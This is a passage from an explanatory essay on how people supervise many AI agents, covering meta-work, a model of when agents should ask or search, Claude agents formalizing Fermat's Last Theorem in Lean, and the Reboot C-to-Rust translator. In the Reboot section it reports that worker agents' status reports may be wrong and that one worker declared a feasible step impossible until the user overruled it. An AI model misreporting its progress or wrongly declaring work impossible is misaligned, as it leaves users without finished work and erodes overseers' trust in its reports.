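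Employees have responded with what the study calls meta-work. They write instructions for agents, plan and review the work of several agents, and build monitoring tools, such as an agent that sorts other agents' requests by urgency. This is mostly work on the harness rather than on a single run. Dominguez (2026), in *The Agent Workforce Kit*, places the rise from 10 to 22 percent of sessions between fall 2025 and spring 2026, and adds that written standing instructions grew from a few hundred to 8,500 in a year.

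If half of the 2,000 summaries came from each period, sampling error could account for only about three points of the rise. Mistakes by the classifier are a bigger uncertainty. The 22 percent figure is a share of sessions, so it doesn't measure how much of their working time employees spend managing agents. It also doesn't measure whether the new tools save more attention than they take to build.

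The study found some evidence that less supervision hasn't led to obviously worse code. Among code by the same person in the same month and directory, employees deleted or reverted agent-written code no more often than code written by hand. But people revert code when they notice a problem, and an engineer who can read only a small part of the output will probably miss some problems.

### When an agent should search and when it should ask

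Agents sometimes ask a person for information they could have found themselves. In *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, Wang, Liu and Wang calculate when an agent should look for missing information itself and when it should ask a person.

Their main example is a purchasing manager with several agents, each buying something different. One agent doesn't know the longest acceptable delivery time, which may appear in earlier orders. In each period, the agent can search those orders or do work that doesn't depend on the answer, such as comparing prices. It can also send the manager a question and carry on while it waits. The manager is available only some of the time and answers at most one question per period.

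Each failed search makes the next one less promising. Suppose the records contain the answer with probability p, and a search finds a recorded answer with probability α. After k failures, the next search succeeds with probability

p · α · (1 − α)^k / (1 − p + p · (1 − α)^k)

With p = 0.8 and α = 0.5, this gives the following figures.

| Failed searches so far | Chance that the records contain the answer | Chance that the next search finds it |
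|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 40% |
| 1 | 67% | 33% |
| 2 | 50% | 25% |
| 3 | 33% | 17% |
| 4 | 20% | 10% |

Out of 100 such cases, the records contain the answer in 80, and the first search finds it in 40. Of the remaining 60 cases, 40 have a recorded answer. The second search finds half of those answers, so it succeeds in 20 of the 60, or 33 percent.

The right number of searches depends on how much a question disturbs the manager. In one of the paper's examples, each period of delay and each answer carries a penalty of 1 unit, and each search carries a penalty of 0.1. The manager is available half the time, p is 0.6 and α is 0.5. If the penalty for notifying the manager is at most 1.5, the agent should ask at once. At 3 it should ask after one failed search, and at 8 after three. Once it has asked, it should keep searching whenever the manager is unavailable, until five searches have failed.

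### Why asking early can pay

An agent with other work to do may do better to ask its question sooner, because it can do that work while the manager answers. If the agent searches for the answer instead, it uses time it could have spent on that work.

In the paper's example, one search settles whether the records contain the answer, which they do in half of all cases. Delay, notification and answers cost one unit each, a search costs 0.1, and the manager is again available half the time. The paper gives both costs for the agent with work left, and the other two costs can be derived from its model.

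| | Search first | Ask first |
|---|---|---|
| Agent has nothing else to do | 3.10 | 3.30 |
| Agent has one period of other work left | 3.60 | 3.55 |

Asking first has a lower cost in the second row partly because, if the manager isn't available at once, the agent can search the records while it waits and withdraw its question if it finds the answer. If the agent had to stop searching once it had asked, asking first would cost 4.00 by the same calculation, and the agent would do better to search first.

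The option to withdraw lowers the total cost in this example by just over 1 percent, but the manager's chance of having to answer rises from 50 to 75 percent because the agent now asks in cases where a search would have been enough. Wang, Liu and Wang conclude that people shouldn't judge an agent only by how rarely it asks. The example shows that early questions can lower the total cost, but it doesn't show a large saving.

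### Which question to answer first

When several questions are waiting, answering the one with the highest urgency score first does not always give the best order. Wang, Liu and Wang prove that this is true of any score based on each task by itself. Their example has up to three purchases and a manager who is always available.

| Purchase | Cost of each period of delay | Chance that a search finds the answer |
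|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 75% |
| B | 1 | 10% |
| C | 0.5 | 0% |

If only A and B are waiting, the manager should answer A, because the total cost is 6.10, compared with 6.14 for answering B. B's agent will probably search without success and have to wait for the manager, but delaying B adds little to the total cost.

If C is waiting too, the manager should answer B first, which gives a total of 7.36, compared with 7.65 for answering A first. While the manager answers B, the agent for A searches and has a 75 percent chance of finding the answer itself, which would leave the manager free to answer C next. If the manager answered A first, B and C would probably both still need an answer afterwards. Adding C changes the best order even though A and B are the same as before, so no fixed scores for A and B can be right in both cases. Still, when all three are waiting, always answering the most urgent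 question first raises the total by only 4 percent.

To find a good order without calculating every possibility, the researchers take the tasks in pairs and work out how much greater the loss is when two tasks share one person than when each has its own. Suppose two tasks can continue only with an answer from the manager, who is available half the time, and each period of delay loses 4 units for one task and 1 for the other. The manager should answer the more urgent question first. The other task then waits two extra periods on average, so sharing the manager loses 2 units. The researchers add up these losses over all pairs and use the total to decide which agents should search, which should ask and which the manager should answer.

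The researchers tested the method on 864 synthetic cases with three or four tasks each. On average, its cost was within 0.07 percent of the best possible and 18 to 31 percent below that of three common rules for when to ask. They also tested it with language-model agents doing purchasing tasks in Codex. The agents completed every task correctly, and the method had the lowest average cost in every setting tested.

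These results are strong, but the problem is simplified. The method requires the probability that a search will succeed, and it assumes that every answer is correct. The problems in the synthetic test are also much smaller than the one facing a person with thirty agents. Better scheduling of questions doesn't help with mistakes that the agents haven't noticed.

### Fermat's Last Theorem: a proof checker and a shared plan

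A person can direct far more agents if something else checks most of their work. In August 2026, dozens of Claude agents wrote a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. The theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any whole number n above 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995, and the agents wrote a simplified version of it in Lean, a language whose proofs a computer can check step by step.

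Anthropic reports that people's mathematical input consisted of occasional high-level instructions from Tianyi Peng, the researcher who started the project. One was "push [the] Mazur [theorem] to be done soon", referring to a result that the proof depends on. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, people wrote no mathematics and no Lean code except the one-line statement of the theorem. If the agents had needed as much attention as those in the fan-out example, even 24 of them would have kept four people busy around the clock.

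Lean did most of the checking. It accepts a proof only if every step follows, so an agent learned that a proof was wrong without anyone reading it. But Lean can't determine which theorem an agent should work on next. To choose one, the agents used Prove2Me, a platform where they kept a shared graph of theorem statements and the dependencies between them. Each statement also had a plain-language description, which helped agents find and reuse one another's results.

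Lean also can't stop an agent from spending days trying to prove a false statement. Other agents therefore usually checked each statement before anyone tried to prove it, and they caught several false ones early. They also corrected plans. On the third day, after one agent pointed out a mistake, another dropped its approach to one step. On the fourth, an agent noticed that a result estimated to take a few days depended on a theorem estimated to take months.

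The first attempts, before the switch to Prove2Me, had failed. The agents made some early progress but soon lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively. About 7 percent of the final proof, excluding generated boilerplate, comes from those attempts. They also used Lean, so a proof checker evidently wasn't enough without a shared record of what the agents had proved and what remained to be done. But Prove2Me also sped up checking and made searching easier, so the graph may not account for all of the improvement.

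People could leave the details to the agents because the goal fit on one line. If that line had stated a different theorem, Lean would have accepted a proof of the wrong thing, so a separate program confirmed that it matched the statement in Mathlib, the main public library of Lean proofs. Wiener's advice to be sure of the purpose was unusually easy to follow here. But Lean guarantees only that the proof is correct. The proof has 13 million lines, over five times as many as Mathlib, and is not yet in a form that could be added to Mathlib.

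### Translating C to Rust: tests instead of proofs

Most software has no one-line definition of success, so its developers have to rely on tests. In *Mostly Automatic Translation of Language Interpreters from C to Safe Rust*, Wang, Paulsen and colleagues (2026) describe Reboot, a system of agents that translates programs from C into Rust, a language that prevents many memory errors. They used it on six interpreters (programs that run code written in another language), the largest of which had about 23,000 lines.

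Reboot first removes features from the C program one or a few at a time until a minimal version is left. It translates that version into Rust and then restores the features step by step. Each version is a complete program, so the system can test it before going on. This limits how much work an agent can build on a mistake.

A worker agent reports its status after every attempt. The report may be wrong, so the system compares it with the results and with earlier attempts.

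| The worker reports that | The system |
|---|---|
| It is stuck or needs more time | Suggests a next step, and may ask for help if the worker is going in circles |
| It has finished | Compiles, tests and reviews the code, and returns any problems to the worker |
| The task is impossible | Always asks for help |
| (It has crashed or produced unusable output) | Resumes or restarts it, and asks for help if that fails |

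In one step, a worker had to add support for text patterns to a JavaScript interpreter. The program passed 122 of 168 tests after the first attempt, then 129, 143, 150 and finally all 168. The review still found 11 compiler warnings, which the worker fixed, and no person had to step in. In another translation, a worker declared a step impossible, and the user overruled it. Requests for help can go to a higher-level system or to the user, who gives guidance or clarifies the goal but doesn't repair the code.

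Each translation took 28 to 90 hours and needed 1 to 11 interventions from the user, at about five minutes each. Even 11 interventions in the shortest run would take only 55 minutes in 28 hours. By the fan-out formula, one person could then direct about 30 translations at once. That estimate is too high in practice because it leaves out the time spent preparing the tests and inspecting the result, and because requests made overnight have to wait.

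All six translations passed every test that the system could use, but they passed only 62 to 92 percent of the tests it had never seen. Unlike Lean, which checks every step of a proof, a test suite checks only the behavior that somebody thought to include. The system didn't ask anyone about the remaining faults because its own tests didn't reveal them. A user with an hour to spare may therefore do better to write more tests before the run than to be available for questions during it.
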